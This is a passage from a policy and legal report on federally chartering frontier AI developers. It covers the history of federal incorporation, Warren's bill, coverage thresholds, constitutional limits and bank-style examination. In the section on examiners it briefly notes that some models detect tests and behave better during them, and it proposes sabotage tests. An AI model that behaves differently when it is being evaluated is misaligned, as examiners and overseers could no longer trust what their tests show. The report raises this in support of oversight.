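The demand for federal charters began with New Jersey's corporate law reforms. In 1893 the state allowed its corporations to buy shares in companies anywhere (Hutchison 2017, *Progressive Era Conceptions of the Corporation*). James Dill, the Wall Street lawyer who devised the reforms, and the governor both held shares in a business that set up New Jersey corporations. About half of all industrial consolidations between 1895 and 1904 incorporated there, and the state's corporate tax revenue rose from under $1 million in 1895 to nearly $3 million in 1905. When Ohio's attorney general sued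 Standard Oil for exceeding its powers under Ohio law, the company reorganised under a New Jersey holding company. Companies could escape any state's strict conditions by leaving.

At a conference on trusts in Chicago in 1899, the Democratic politician William Jennings Bryan proposed that a corporation should need a federal licence to trade outside its home state. Congress took a smaller step in 1903, when it created the Bureau of Corporations inside the new Department of Commerce and Labor. The bureau granted no charters, but it could compel companies in interstate trade, other than railroads, to produce documents and testimony, and the president decided what to publish. Its first head, James Garfield, recommended a compulsory federal licence in 1904, but Congress did not act on it. CAISI, which tests AI models by agreement, still lacks the bureau's power to compel documents and testimony.

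Under the Hepburn bill of 1908, a company could choose to register with the bureau, disclose its finances and contracts, and submit proposed agreements to the commissioner. If he did not object within 30 days, the company would have gained some protection from prosecution under the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890. Lawyers for large corporations helped draft the bill, which also offered unions some relief from antitrust suits. The National Association of Manufacturers opposed this relief, and union leaders thought it too weak. Senators objected to letting an executive official excuse conduct that the Sherman Act forbade, and the bill died in committee.

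President Taft's bill of 1910 was voluntary as well. A company engaged in interstate trade could incorporate under federal law and escape much conflicting state regulation. In return it would report to the federal government, issue shares only for their full value and, in general, own no shares in other companies. It would remain subject to the Sherman Act, so big business had little reason to fight for the bill. Defenders of state authority opposed it, as did progressives who expected it to protect the trusts. Congress never voted on it. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act condemned only unreasonable restraints of trade, which gave large companies some of the tolerance they had wanted from registration.

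Two presidents, both major parties, big business, organised labour and the farm lobby had all supported federal chartering in some form. An earlier historian, Melvin Urofsky, concluded that they agreed on broad goals and failed over the details. Hutchison disagrees. He argues that some supporters wanted federal law to replace permissive state laws like New Jersey's, while others wanted it to replace restrictive ones like Ohio's, so any bill was bound to lose one group. On his account, states kept control of corporate law by default, without Congress ever deciding that they should.

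AI charters could attract the same kind of coalition. A developer may welcome a federal charter that overrides the California, New York and Illinois statutes, while Jayapal's supporters want one that adds to them. The two groups would disagree about the clause on state law before they got to safety.

### Licensing in the 1930s and federal charters in the 1970s

Senator Joseph O'Mahoney, a Wyoming Democrat, proposed compulsory federal licences in 1935 and later joined with William Borah, an Idaho Republican. Their bills would have required corporations in interstate commerce to hold a licence from the Federal Trade Commission. The licence would have banned companies from employing children, required them to respect collective bargaining, and limited their ownership of shares in other companies. Business groups opposed giving the commission so much control over ordinary companies, and President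 Franklin Roosevelt never adopted the proposal. In 1938 Congress set up an inquiry into economic concentration with O'Mahoney as chairman. The inquiry recommended national charters in 1941, but with war approaching, Congress had little time for them.

Narrower laws had meanwhile met much of the demand for federal chartering. *Federal Incorporation*, a 1934 paper, listed three objectives for a federal law: antitrust control, a simpler, more uniform corporation law, and protection for shareholders, investors and creditors. The Federal Trade Commission, which replaced the Bureau of Corporations under a 1914 law, already served the antitrust purpose. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 protected investors without changing state incorporation, and the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 restricted child labour. Each of these laws gave some supporters of chartering a reason to stop pursuing it. That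 history counts against Jayapal's hope that a combined bill will hold together better than separate ones.

In 1974 William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, gave supporters of federal incorporation a new argument. He argued that because managers choose where a company incorporates and states want the fees, states compete by favouring managers over shareholders. Cary called this a race to the bottom and blamed Delaware, which had long since overtaken New Jersey as the leading state for incorporation. He thought federal incorporation was politically unrealistic and instead proposed compulsory federal minimum standards for public companies, which would have kept their state charters.

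Ralph Nader, Mark Green and Joel Seligman went further in *Taming the Giant Corporation* (1976), which proposed compulsory federal charters for industrial, retail and transport companies with more than $250 million in annual sales or more than 10,000 employees. Outsiders would fill the boards, each director would oversee an area such as consumer safety or the environment, and companies would disclose far more about their conduct. Business organisations opposed the plan. The Corporate Democracy Act of 1980, a House bill with similar aims, never reached a vote, and that November voters elected a president and a Senate majority committed to less regulation.

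Critics also attacked the theory. Ralph Winter, a Yale law professor, argued in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company that chose a state with bad law. Its managers would struggle to raise money and be more likely to lose their jobs in a takeover, so competition should push states towards good law. Robert Daines later found that Delaware companies were worth more relative to their assets than similar companies elsewhere, though other researchers found that the difference faded. A third group of scholars doubts that states compete much. They see Congress as the only serious threat to Delaware, where more than half of public companies and nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 were incorporated in 2013.

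Cary and Winter disagree about whether state law serves shareholders. Winter's mechanism gives little assurance of AI safety, because a share price reflects harm to third parties only when the company expects to pay for it. But Cary's argument does not justify AI charters either, because Delaware does not regulate what a laboratory may train, and Congress could set safety rules for every developer without changing where any of them incorporates.

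### Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act

*The Accountable Capitalism Act* (Warren, 2018) would have made the charter compulsory and given companies that were already large two years to get one. House Democrats introduced a companion bill later that year. Warren reintroduced her bill in January 2020, when Flook, in *Warren Bill Would Mandate Sweeping Corporate Governance Political Spending Reforms*, described it as a long shot in a Republican Senate. She introduced it again on December 11, 2024, three weeks before that Congress ended. No version has reached a vote.

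The threshold for needing a charter has stayed at $1 billion in yearly gross receipts. A chartered company's directors would have to balance profit against a public benefit, much as Anthropic's and OpenAI's directors already must. Employees would elect at least 40% of the board. Political spending would need approval from 75% of directors and 75% of shareholders, and executives could not sell shares within five years of receiving them. Harvard economist Jeffrey Miron objected that the burden would fall on honest companies and drive them and their jobs abroad, according to an American Booksellers Association report of his remarks to CNBC.

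The U.S. Senate's *Accountable Capitalism Act* (2024) shows how much the reach of a charter requirement depends on definitions. It covers corporations and limited liability companies organised under state law, but does not mention limited partnerships. It combines the receipts of companies under common control and lets the chartering office write rules against deliberate avoidance. A company that moved its parent to Ireland would still need a charter for a large American subsidiary. But the Irish parent would choose up to 60% of the subsidiary's directors, and American employees would have no vote in electing the parent's own board.

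The charter would also be required in addition to state incorporation instead of replacing it, which makes it closer to a licence. A company that failed to get a charter would no longer count as a corporation "for the purposes of Federal law", and courts would have to work out what that means for its contracts and taxes. The bill's definition of an employee includes contractors, interns and job applicants, so a literal reading would let applicants vote for directors.

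OpenAI and Anthropic have both passed $1 billion in revenue, so Warren's bill would cover them along with Walmart. It is doubtful whether employee directors would make them more cautious. Staff at AI companies often hold shares, and in November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman brought him back.

### Three thresholds applied to four companies

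The table applies three thresholds to four companies with invented but plausible figures. Each threshold stands alone, and revenue means worldwide revenue.

| Company | Worth $1 billion? | Revenue of $500 million? | Trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory: worth $800 billion, revenue $40 billion, largest run 10²⁷ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Well-funded start-up: worth $5 billion, no revenue, largest run 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No |
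| Cloud company with an AI unit: worth $2 trillion, revenue $400 billion, largest run 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Foreign open-weight developer: worth $20 billion, revenue $200 million, largest run 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes, on paper | No | Yes, on paper |

The large laboratory could not plausibly escape any of the three tests. The start-up meets only the valuation test, and it could avoid that by borrowing through notes that convert into shares later, at a price not yet fixed. A private company's value is set when investors buy shares at an agreed price, and these notes postpone that. A fall in the stock market might also release a company from its charter without any change in its models.

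A revenue test would miss a laboratory that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, was reportedly valued at $32 billion in 2025, before it had released a product. A company with sales could avoid the test by splitting in two. Suppose a developer earning $700 million a year puts its models in one company and its sales staff in another. The sales company collects the $700 million from customers and pays the model company $400 million for access. If the law covers only companies that have both trained a frontier model and earned $500 million, it covers neither of them.

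Warren's rule on common control would treat the two companies as one again, because the tax provisions it borrows generally apply when the same owners hold more than half of each. The owners could avoid the rule by selling 51% of the sales company to outsiders. A drafter can counter this with a broader test of control, based on exclusive contracts and shared managers as well as stock ownership. But a test that broad might also combine a cloud company with an independent laboratory in which the cloud company holds a large minority stake.

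The cloud company passes the revenue test mainly on business unrelated to AI, so a drafter must choose between the whole firm and its AI unit, as with Amazon under Jayapal's framework. The company falls below the compute threshold, even though other developers may train frontier models in its data centres. It could stay below the threshold by training several smaller models to work together, or by building on another developer's open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and counting only the operations it added.

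A rule would stop most of these manoeuvres if it counted affiliates and covered any company that crossed either 10²⁶ operations or $1 billion in yearly AI spending. The start-up would remain outside until it crossed one of those thresholds, which is defensible while its models are well behind the frontier.

The foreign developer is harder to regulate. Warren's definition would exclude it because no American state created it. A law could instead cover anyone who offers a model in the United States, but a developer with no American office or assets could ignore it, and people could still download the model's weights. American cloud companies that host the model are easier to regulate. Congress could forbid them to offer models from unchartered developers, although users could still run the weights on their own machines.

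## Checking what the Constitution allows

Any company covered by a charter law can challenge it in court. Judges would probably uphold the basic requirement to hold a charter, because the Supreme Court settled most of that question between 1819 and the 1930s. The legally weaker parts of the current proposals are approval of models before release, an unpaid transfer of shares and, since June 2026, a regulator whom the president cannot dismiss at will.

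### Power to charter companies and regulate their business

The Constitution does not list creating corporations among Congress's powers. Maryland relied on that omission when it tried to tax the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress had chartered in 1816. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the Supreme Court upheld the charter. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that a corporation is always a means to some other end, and that Congress may choose any suitable means of using the powers it does have, such as taxing, borrowing and regulating commerce among the states. In *Luxton v. North River Bridge Co.* (1894) the Court relied on the commerce power to uphold Congress's creation of a company to bridge the Hudson River.

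OpenAI sells ChatGPT in every state, so the commerce power easily covers it. A laboratory with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence in 2025, is a slightly harder case, but *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use because such growing, taken together, affected the interstate market. A laboratory that buys chips and computing time in a national market is harder to call purely local than those patients were.

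Federal incorporation carries an extra risk because *Hopkins Federal Savings v. Cleary* (1935) held that Congress could not let Wisconsin savings associations convert to federal ones against the state's wishes. Later rulings have widened federal power so much that courts may now give the case little weight. A drafter can avoid the question by requiring a federal charter on top of state incorporation, as Warren's bill does.

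Congress can also override state AI laws, but only by regulating companies rather than state legislatures. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, because it gave orders to the states. The FRONTIER Act's original bar on new state obligations would be safest if it gave developers such as Anthropic a right to operate under federal rules alone.

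For utility duties, the starting point is *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Illinois had capped storage charges at Chicago's grain elevators. Nine firms controlled these elevators, through which much Western grain reached Eastern markets. The Court upheld the cap because the owners had put their property to a use that affected the public. Judges later treated businesses "affected with a public interest" as a special class and struck down price rules for others. *Nebbia v. New York* (1934) ended that practice. Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, had sold two quarts of milk and a loaf of bread for 18 cents, the state's minimum price for the milk alone. The Court upheld his conviction 5–4 and held that a state may regulate prices in any business if the rule is reasonable and not arbitrary. In 1940, the Court also upheld federal minimum prices for coal.

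Congress could therefore require Microsoft to offer all AI developers the same terms on its Azure cloud without first proving that Azure is a natural monopoly. It is up to legislators to decide whether AI resembles a utility.

Limits on entry need more care. Two federal appeals courts have struck down state rules that let only licensed funeral directors sell coffins. They held that protecting one group of sellers from competition is not by itself a legitimate purpose, though another appeals court disagrees. An authority that refused a start-up a charter for failing its safety tests would have a strong defense, but if it refused because the country already had enough AI companies, the start-up could challenge the decision on the same grounds as in the coffin cases.

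### Price limits, divestiture and transfers of shares

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and a regulator can set a price so low that it counts as a taking. *Smyth v. Ames* (1898) entitled Nebraska's railroads to a fair return on the "fair value" of their property. This rule was circular, because a railroad's value depends partly on the prices it may charge.

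In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the Supreme Court stopped prescribing how regulators must set rates and began judging the rates themselves. The commission had ordered a West Virginia gas company to cut its prices enough to reduce its revenue by about $3.6 million a year. The Court upheld the order because the company could still cover its costs, pay its debts and attract investors. Under *Hope*, a regulator that capped the price of ChatGPT could use any reasonable formula, as long as OpenAI could still raise money on terms that reflected its risks.

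The Constitution doesn't guarantee that a regulated company will make a profit. *Market Street Railway v. Railroad Commission* (1945) upheld a cut in San Francisco streetcar fares from seven cents to six, even though the line was already failing, because competition and falling use had destroyed its value. Likewise, a regulator would not have to rescue OpenAI if cheaper rivals had made it unprofitable. A developer that is free to withdraw its product has an even weaker claim. The Court upheld wartime rent ceilings in *Bowles v. Willingham* (1944) partly because the law did not force anyone to rent out a home.

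*Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989) is the closest precedent for a failed training run. Duquesne had spent about $35 million on nuclear plants that it later cancelled, and Pennsylvania law barred it from charging customers for plants that never operated. The Court found no taking because the company's overall return remained adequate. But it warned that a state might violate the Constitution by switching rate-setting methods so that investors bore the losses from bad investments and were denied the gains from good ones. Congress could create the same problem if it left AI prices unregulated while developers were losing money, then imposed cost-based prices once one of them succeeded.

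Courts judge most other economic rules by the test in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which upheld the city's refusal to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. They weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action, and owners usually lose. Forced divestiture has an even closer precedent in *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946), which upheld a law that broke up sprawling utility holding companies. The Court found no taking because shareholders would receive either the separated businesses or the money from selling them. Google could likewise turn Gemini into a separate company and give the shares to its existing shareholders. Google would have a stronger takings claim if the deadline were so short that it had to sell Gemini for a fraction of its value.

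When the government physically takes property, courts require payment without weighing other factors. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a New Deal programme that supported raisin prices by making growers hand over part of their crop, 47% of it in one season. The government argued that growers had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling produce is not a special privilege that the government may grant in exchange for part of the crop.

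Sanders's demand for 50% of a company's shares looks much like the raisin programme. He would defend the bill as a tax, since ordinary taxes are not takings. But the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, other than an income tax, among the states by population, and a tax on property is direct. Supporters could answer that the bill taxes the privilege of doing AI business as a corporation, which is how the Supreme Court justified the corporate income tax in *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911). But that tax was 1% of a company's income, payable in money, and the Court has never ruled on a tax that companies must pay in their own shares. Paying the market price for the shares would remove the takings problem but cost trillions of dollars.

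Inspections and compulsory testing are constitutionally safer, although *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) complicates them. California had let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, and the Court held that this right of entry was a physical taking. It made an exception for health and safety inspections that the government requires in return for a permit, if they relate to the risk and are roughly proportionate to it. Federal inspectors could probably work inside Anthropic on that basis.

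The same exchange can cover access to trade secrets. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) let the Environmental Protection Agency require confidential data from companies that wanted to sell pesticides, as long as they knew beforehand how the agency would use it. The Court distinguished that case in *Horne*, writing that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A rule that made Anthropic give testers access to its model weights would therefore depend on persuading judges that frontier models are dangerous, as pesticides are, so a statute should include congressional findings about the danger.

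### Model releases and freedom of speech

If releasing a model counts as speech, requiring government approval first may be a prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed on speech before it occurs. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional.

The argument that software is speech goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. Export rules treated the program as a munition and required a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that its source code was expression because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The panel also held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the court never ruled. Other appeals courts have agreed that code can be expression. But in *Universal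 City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one of those courts upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

Meta's open-weight Llama models fit *Corley* better than *Bernstein* because nobody reads a model's billions of numbers to learn its author's ideas. A paper by Meta's researchers explaining how they trained Llama would have much stronger protection. Meta could reply that its models produce text, which it shaped through deliberate choices.

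*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives that reply some support. The Court concluded that Facebook and YouTube engage in expression when they choose and arrange other people's posts according to their own standards. Anthropic similarly writes standards for how its Claude models should answer. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that a platform might have a weaker claim if it left the decisions to an AI tool, since no person would then have chosen to express anything.

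Trial judges reached different results in 2025 because they faced different speakers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed her son's death on a chatbot. The federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's words were speech, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive AI-made election content after Kohls, who had used AI to make a parody video of Kamala Harris, challenged it. Kohls was plainly expressing himself, with AI only as his tool. A model that refuses to help anyone make such a video affects many speakers like him, so rules about a model's political output are more vulnerable to constitutional challenge than rules about its ability to break into computers.

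If Jayapal's framework required OpenAI to get federal approval before a release, a court that saw the rule as aimed at what the model can do would apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. Tests for cyberattack skills would probably meet that standard. But a chatbot often does harm through its text, as when it explains how to make a pathogen more contagious, and a court that focused on the text would demand a much stronger justification. In 1979 a federal judge did block a magazine article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

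A drafter can prepare for either view by adopting the safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Under these safeguards, the official must decide quickly, go to court to keep a ban in force, and bear the burden of proof there. The statute should also list the dangerous abilities that justify refusal. Jayapal's phrase "facilitate crime" is so broad that officials could use it to refuse a model whose politics they disliked.

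Checks on training and internal use raise fewer First Amendment problems than checks on publication, because a company that runs a model on its own computers is not yet communicating with anyone.

The First Amendment also limits what the government may demand in return for a charter. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could control how the groups used its money, but not what views they held outside the program. Similarly, a charter could require xAI to test whether its Grok model helps people build weapons, but could not require Grok to praise the president. The First Amendment also restricts informal pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York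 official for allegedly threatening insurance companies with enforcement unless they cut ties with it. An AI regulator who hinted that renewing a charter depended on making a chatbot friendlier to the government would face the same kind of claim, although the company would have to risk its charter to bring it.

Warren's supermajority rule for political spending is also open to constitutional challenge, because *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) protects such spending by corporations. The opinion mentions shareholders' control through "the procedures of corporate democracy" as an alternative to a ban, which supports Warren's approach, but the 75% threshold would let a minority block the company's political spending.

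### Granting and revoking charters

Under the framework from the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, Congress itself would approve the largest companies. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) means that each approval would have to pass both chambers and go to the president for signature. The president could therefore veto OpenAI's charter, as Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's charter in 1832.

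Congress may not pass a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person without trial. The Supreme Court has not decided whether this protects corporations, but lower courts have assumed that it does. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a law that barred federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. The court reasoned that Congress was guarding against a security risk rather than punishing past conduct. A statute that excluded OpenAI by name as a penalty for the Hugging Face breach would be harder to defend.

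Inaction by Congress would be harder to challenge. Companies have no constitutional right to a hearing before Congress, so a charter could lapse after ten years because a renewal bill never reached a vote. A drafter who wants companies to receive reasons for a renewal decision and be able to appeal it should give that decision to an agency.

Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, a test that is easy to meet. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the fees that support universal telephone service, although Congress had set no numerical limit on them. The Court also accepted a private company's role in running the programme because the Federal Communications Commission remained in control. The FRONTIER Act's private verification organisations would also work under government control, since only the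 Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model.

Vague statutes have also become easier to challenge in court. Judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires agencies to have clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. If Congress left the new authority to decide how structural separation applies to Amazon, the company could argue that Congress never clearly authorized splitting its AI business from its retail business.

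A company that holds a charter has a property interest in it, so due process requires notice and a hearing before revocation. The hearing can be informal. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a case about the dismissal of a Federal Reserve governor, Supreme Court justices repeated a standard from a 1908 dispute over property assessments, which gives a right to answer "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal". In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing later. *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947) upheld the seizure of a California savings association before any hearing, partly because such seizures were a long-standing practice in banking. An inspector could probably order Anthropic to shut down a model immediately if the statute guaranteed a prompt review.

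*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the government seeks civil penalties, so an AI regulator should plan to sue for its penalties in federal court.

Congress should also reserve the right to amend charters. In the *Sinking-Fund Cases* (1879), the Court upheld a new requirement that the Union Pacific and Central Pacific railroads set money aside for their debts, because Congress had reserved the power to amend their founding statutes. A developer whose charter lacked such a clause could argue that each new safety rule broke its agreement with the government.

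### When a chartered company counts as the government

A charter can make a company part of the government even if no one intended it to. Amtrak, the passenger railroad that Congress created in 1970, refused to display a political advertisement on a billboard in New York's Penn Station, and the artist, Michael Lebron, sued. Congress had declared by statute that Amtrak was not a government agency, but in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995) the Court ruled that the First Amendment applied to it anyway. A corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government created it by special law to further governmental objectives and kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

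Neither a federal charter nor heavy regulation by itself makes a company a government actor. *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974) treated a licensed electricity monopoly as a private company when it cut off a customer's electricity. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) adds that federally chartered bodies do not necessarily hold sovereign power, and gives as examples the Boy Scouts, Georgetown University and a society of florists.

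Anthropic would still count as private if officials chose all three of Jayapal's special directors, as long as others chose the majority of the board. A company in which the Sanders fund held half the votes would be closer to counting as part of the government, although Congress would not have created it. If a court treated OpenAI as part of the government, a user could sue because ChatGPT had refused a political request, and the constitutional limits on police searches would apply to the company's own searches of users' conversations. Its directors might also become federal officers whom the president could dismiss.

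### Independence from the president

For 90 years Congress protected many regulators by allowing the president to dismiss them only for cause, usually inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court approved this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), then narrowed the rule in steps. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) it struck down the protection for the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises two chartered companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Court rejected the argument that the agency deserved an exception because it supervised only a few government-sponsored enterprises, so an AI authority could not claim independence on the ground that it supervised only a few laboratories.

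In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. It held that President Trump could dismiss the Federal Trade Commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, as he had done in March 2025 because their service did not fit his priorities. The Court reasoned that the commission uses executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the members of dozens of similar agencies now probably serve at the president's pleasure.

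Jayapal's National AI Charter Authority would also enforce federal law against private companies, so it is hard to see how a court could distinguish it from the Federal Trade Commission. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that Congress had given independent agencies the power to make rules and decide disputes as well as enforce laws, and that the president could now effectively exercise those powers too. He asked whether Congress would have given the agencies so much power if it had known this would happen. Legislators who write an AI charter law will know that the president could effectively exercise the powers they give an agency.

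The Federal Reserve is the one exception so far. In *Trump v. Wilcox* in May 2025, the Court let Trump keep two other officials out of office while they sued. In its order, the Court called the Federal Reserve a "quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan objected that the Federal Reserve's independence had the same legal basis as the other agencies' independence.

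*Cook* turned the remark into law on the same day as *Slaughter*. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over alleged mortgage fraud. By five votes to four, the Court left her in office for now because he had not given her notice and a chance to respond, and it upheld the governors' protection from dismissal without cause. The majority saw in the First and Second Banks of the United States a founding-era principle that politicians should not control monetary policy. Private shareholders had chosen 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors.

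Critics doubt this history. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about current events, objects that the Banks were profit-seeking companies with no responsibility for monetary policy. A Brookings analysis calls the Court's account superficial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Justice Barrett, in dissent, saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. The report also suggests that the Court may look for a founding-era model before it allows any other exception. An AI regulator has no obvious founding-era model. Congress could not solve this by giving the work to the Federal Reserve, because the Court declined in *Cook* to approve any added regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

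The Banks may be a better model for a chartered company than for its regulator, because they were companies themselves and most of their directors answered to shareholders. A president has no power to dismiss a private director of Anthropic, so an independent safety committee on its board could survive where an independent agency could not. The committee would have to be limited to supervising its own company, because licensing rivals would be an exercise of government power.

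Congress can also create an independent body that studies and reports but gives no orders. The majority in *Slaughter* contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform, which may only help Congress legislate. On that basis, an independent testing office could publish its findings about a new OpenAI model, but someone under the president's control would have to decide whether to block the release.

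Procedural rules can partly protect an agency that does give orders. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that includes a member of the minority party. A president could dismiss the minority members, so the statute should require a fixed number of votes rather than a share of the members in office. It must also specify what happens when the agency cannot act. Without a quorum, OpenAI could release no models if each one needs approval, or any model if releases are allowed unless the agency objects.

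A drafter who considers the agency's independence essential should specify what happens if the Court strikes down its leaders' protection from removal by the president. The Court has usually struck down only the unlawful protection and left the agency's powers in place, which here would give the president control over every AI charter. Congress could instead provide that the agency loses its power to refuse or revoke charters if its leaders lose that protection. This would prevent political control through charters, but would also leave dangerous developers without a regulator.

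### Charter features ranked by legal risk

The ranking runs from the feature courts are most likely to uphold to the one they are most likely to strike down. Release approval's place in the ranking is the least certain because the Supreme Court has not decided whether a model or its output is speech.

| Feature | Legal position | Best protection for the drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement to hold a charter | Strong since *McCulloch* | Add it to state incorporation |
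| Equal-treatment rules and price limits | Strong under *Nebbia* and *Hope* | Allow an adequate return; do not switch methods after a success |
| Inspections and safety tests | Good under *Cedar Point*'s exception | Tie each one to a stated danger |
| Structural separation | Good under *North American* | Give owners time to sell or distribute shares |
| Revocation and emergency shutdown | Good with a hearing | Guarantee prompt review by a court |
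| Charter votes in Congress | Valid as statutes, but open to a veto and attainder claims | Let an agency decide under general standards |
| Approval before public release | Unsettled | List the dangerous abilities; set a short deadline |
| Conditions on political spending or a model's opinions | Weak | Leave them out |
| Transfer of shares without payment | Weak under *Horne* | Pay for the shares or collect the tax in money |
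| Protection of the regulator from dismissal | Almost certainly invalid after *Slaughter* | Use quorum rules and private safety committees |

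## Licensing and supervising developers the way national banks are supervised

National banks are the fullest American example of private companies that hold federal charters, compete with one another and work under constant inspection. Congress created them through the National Bank Acts of 1863 and 1864 to replace the notes of hundreds of state-chartered banks with a uniform currency, and to find buyers for Civil War bonds, which national banks had to hold as backing for their own notes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) still grants charters under the 1864 act, and the main banks of JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America hold them. Jayapal's framework models its continuous oversight on this system.

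### From application to opening

At least five organisers apply to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for a national bank charter. They usually apply at the same time to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for deposit insurance. Under the *Comptroller's Licensing Manual*, the OCC investigates the application, takes public comments and may hold a hearing before it decides. It considers whether the proposed managers are honest and experienced, whether the organisers can raise enough capital for the risks they plan to take, and whether the business plan could make money without reckless lending.

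A successful applicant first gets a preliminary approval, usually with conditions. The approval expires if the organisers do not raise the capital within 12 months or open the bank within 18. In its model approval letter, the OCC also requires a bank to give 60 days' notice before departing significantly from its business plan, and to wait for a written statement that the agency does not object.

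An AI developer could apply in much the same way. Anthropic, for example, would submit a training plan instead of a lending plan, stating how much computing power it meant to use, what abilities it expected the model to have, and how it would protect the weights. The agency might approve training first and release later. The 60-day rule is probably the most useful part to copy, because it would require Anthropic to give notice before letting a model work unsupervised on designing its successor.

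The analogy with new banks fails for established developers. A new bank has no customers, so the OCC can refuse it with little harm to anyone except the organisers. OpenAI already serves hundreds of millions of people, and refusing it a charter would mean shutting it down. The OCC's procedure for converting existing banks to national charters, described in *Becoming a National Bank*, is a better model for these developers. Officials can judge an existing bank on its record as well as its plans. A statute could let existing developers keep operating while they applied.

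Bank chartering is also slow compared with AI development. Practitioners quoted in Bank Director's *Applicants Race to Secure National Bank Charters* estimate six to eight months for conditional approval and another year for final approval. They say some companies with conditional approval never received final approval after President Biden took office, so current applicants want to finish before January 2029. A developer might train several models while waiting for a charter, so the agency would have to approve the company once and supervise its models afterwards. Deadlines for final decisions would make it harder for a new administration to let its predecessor's conditional approvals lapse.

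### Examiners, ratings and confidential findings

Examiners inspect most banks every 12 or 18 months. A dedicated team of examiners supervises each of the largest banks all year, and the OCC keeps resident examiners inside some of these banks. The teams meet managers, read internal risk reports and study particular subjects in depth. They also carry out horizontal reviews, in which they ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers.

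A horizontal review would suit frontier developers well. Examiners could run the same sabotage test on the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including models used only internally. Placing twenty examiners at each of six developers would take only 120 people, but the government would have to compete for them with companies that pay far more. The work would also be harder than reading loan files, because some models can detect a test and behave better during it.

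Bank examiners summarise their judgment in a rating called CAMELS, named for the initials of its six components. They score each component and the bank as a whole from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). They use judgment to set the overall score instead of averaging the component scores. An AI regulator could adapt most of the components.

| Component | What bank examiners check | Possible counterpart for an AI developer |
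|---|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | Whether shareholders' money can absorb losses | None that covers a catastrophe |
| Asset quality | Whether borrowers will repay | Dangerous abilities and unreliable behaviour in current models |
| Management | Whether leaders find and fix problems | The same |
| Earnings | Whether profits can rebuild capital | Whether the company can pay for safety work without rushing a release |
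| Liquidity | Whether the bank can meet withdrawals | Whether it can withdraw a model quickly without stranding customers |
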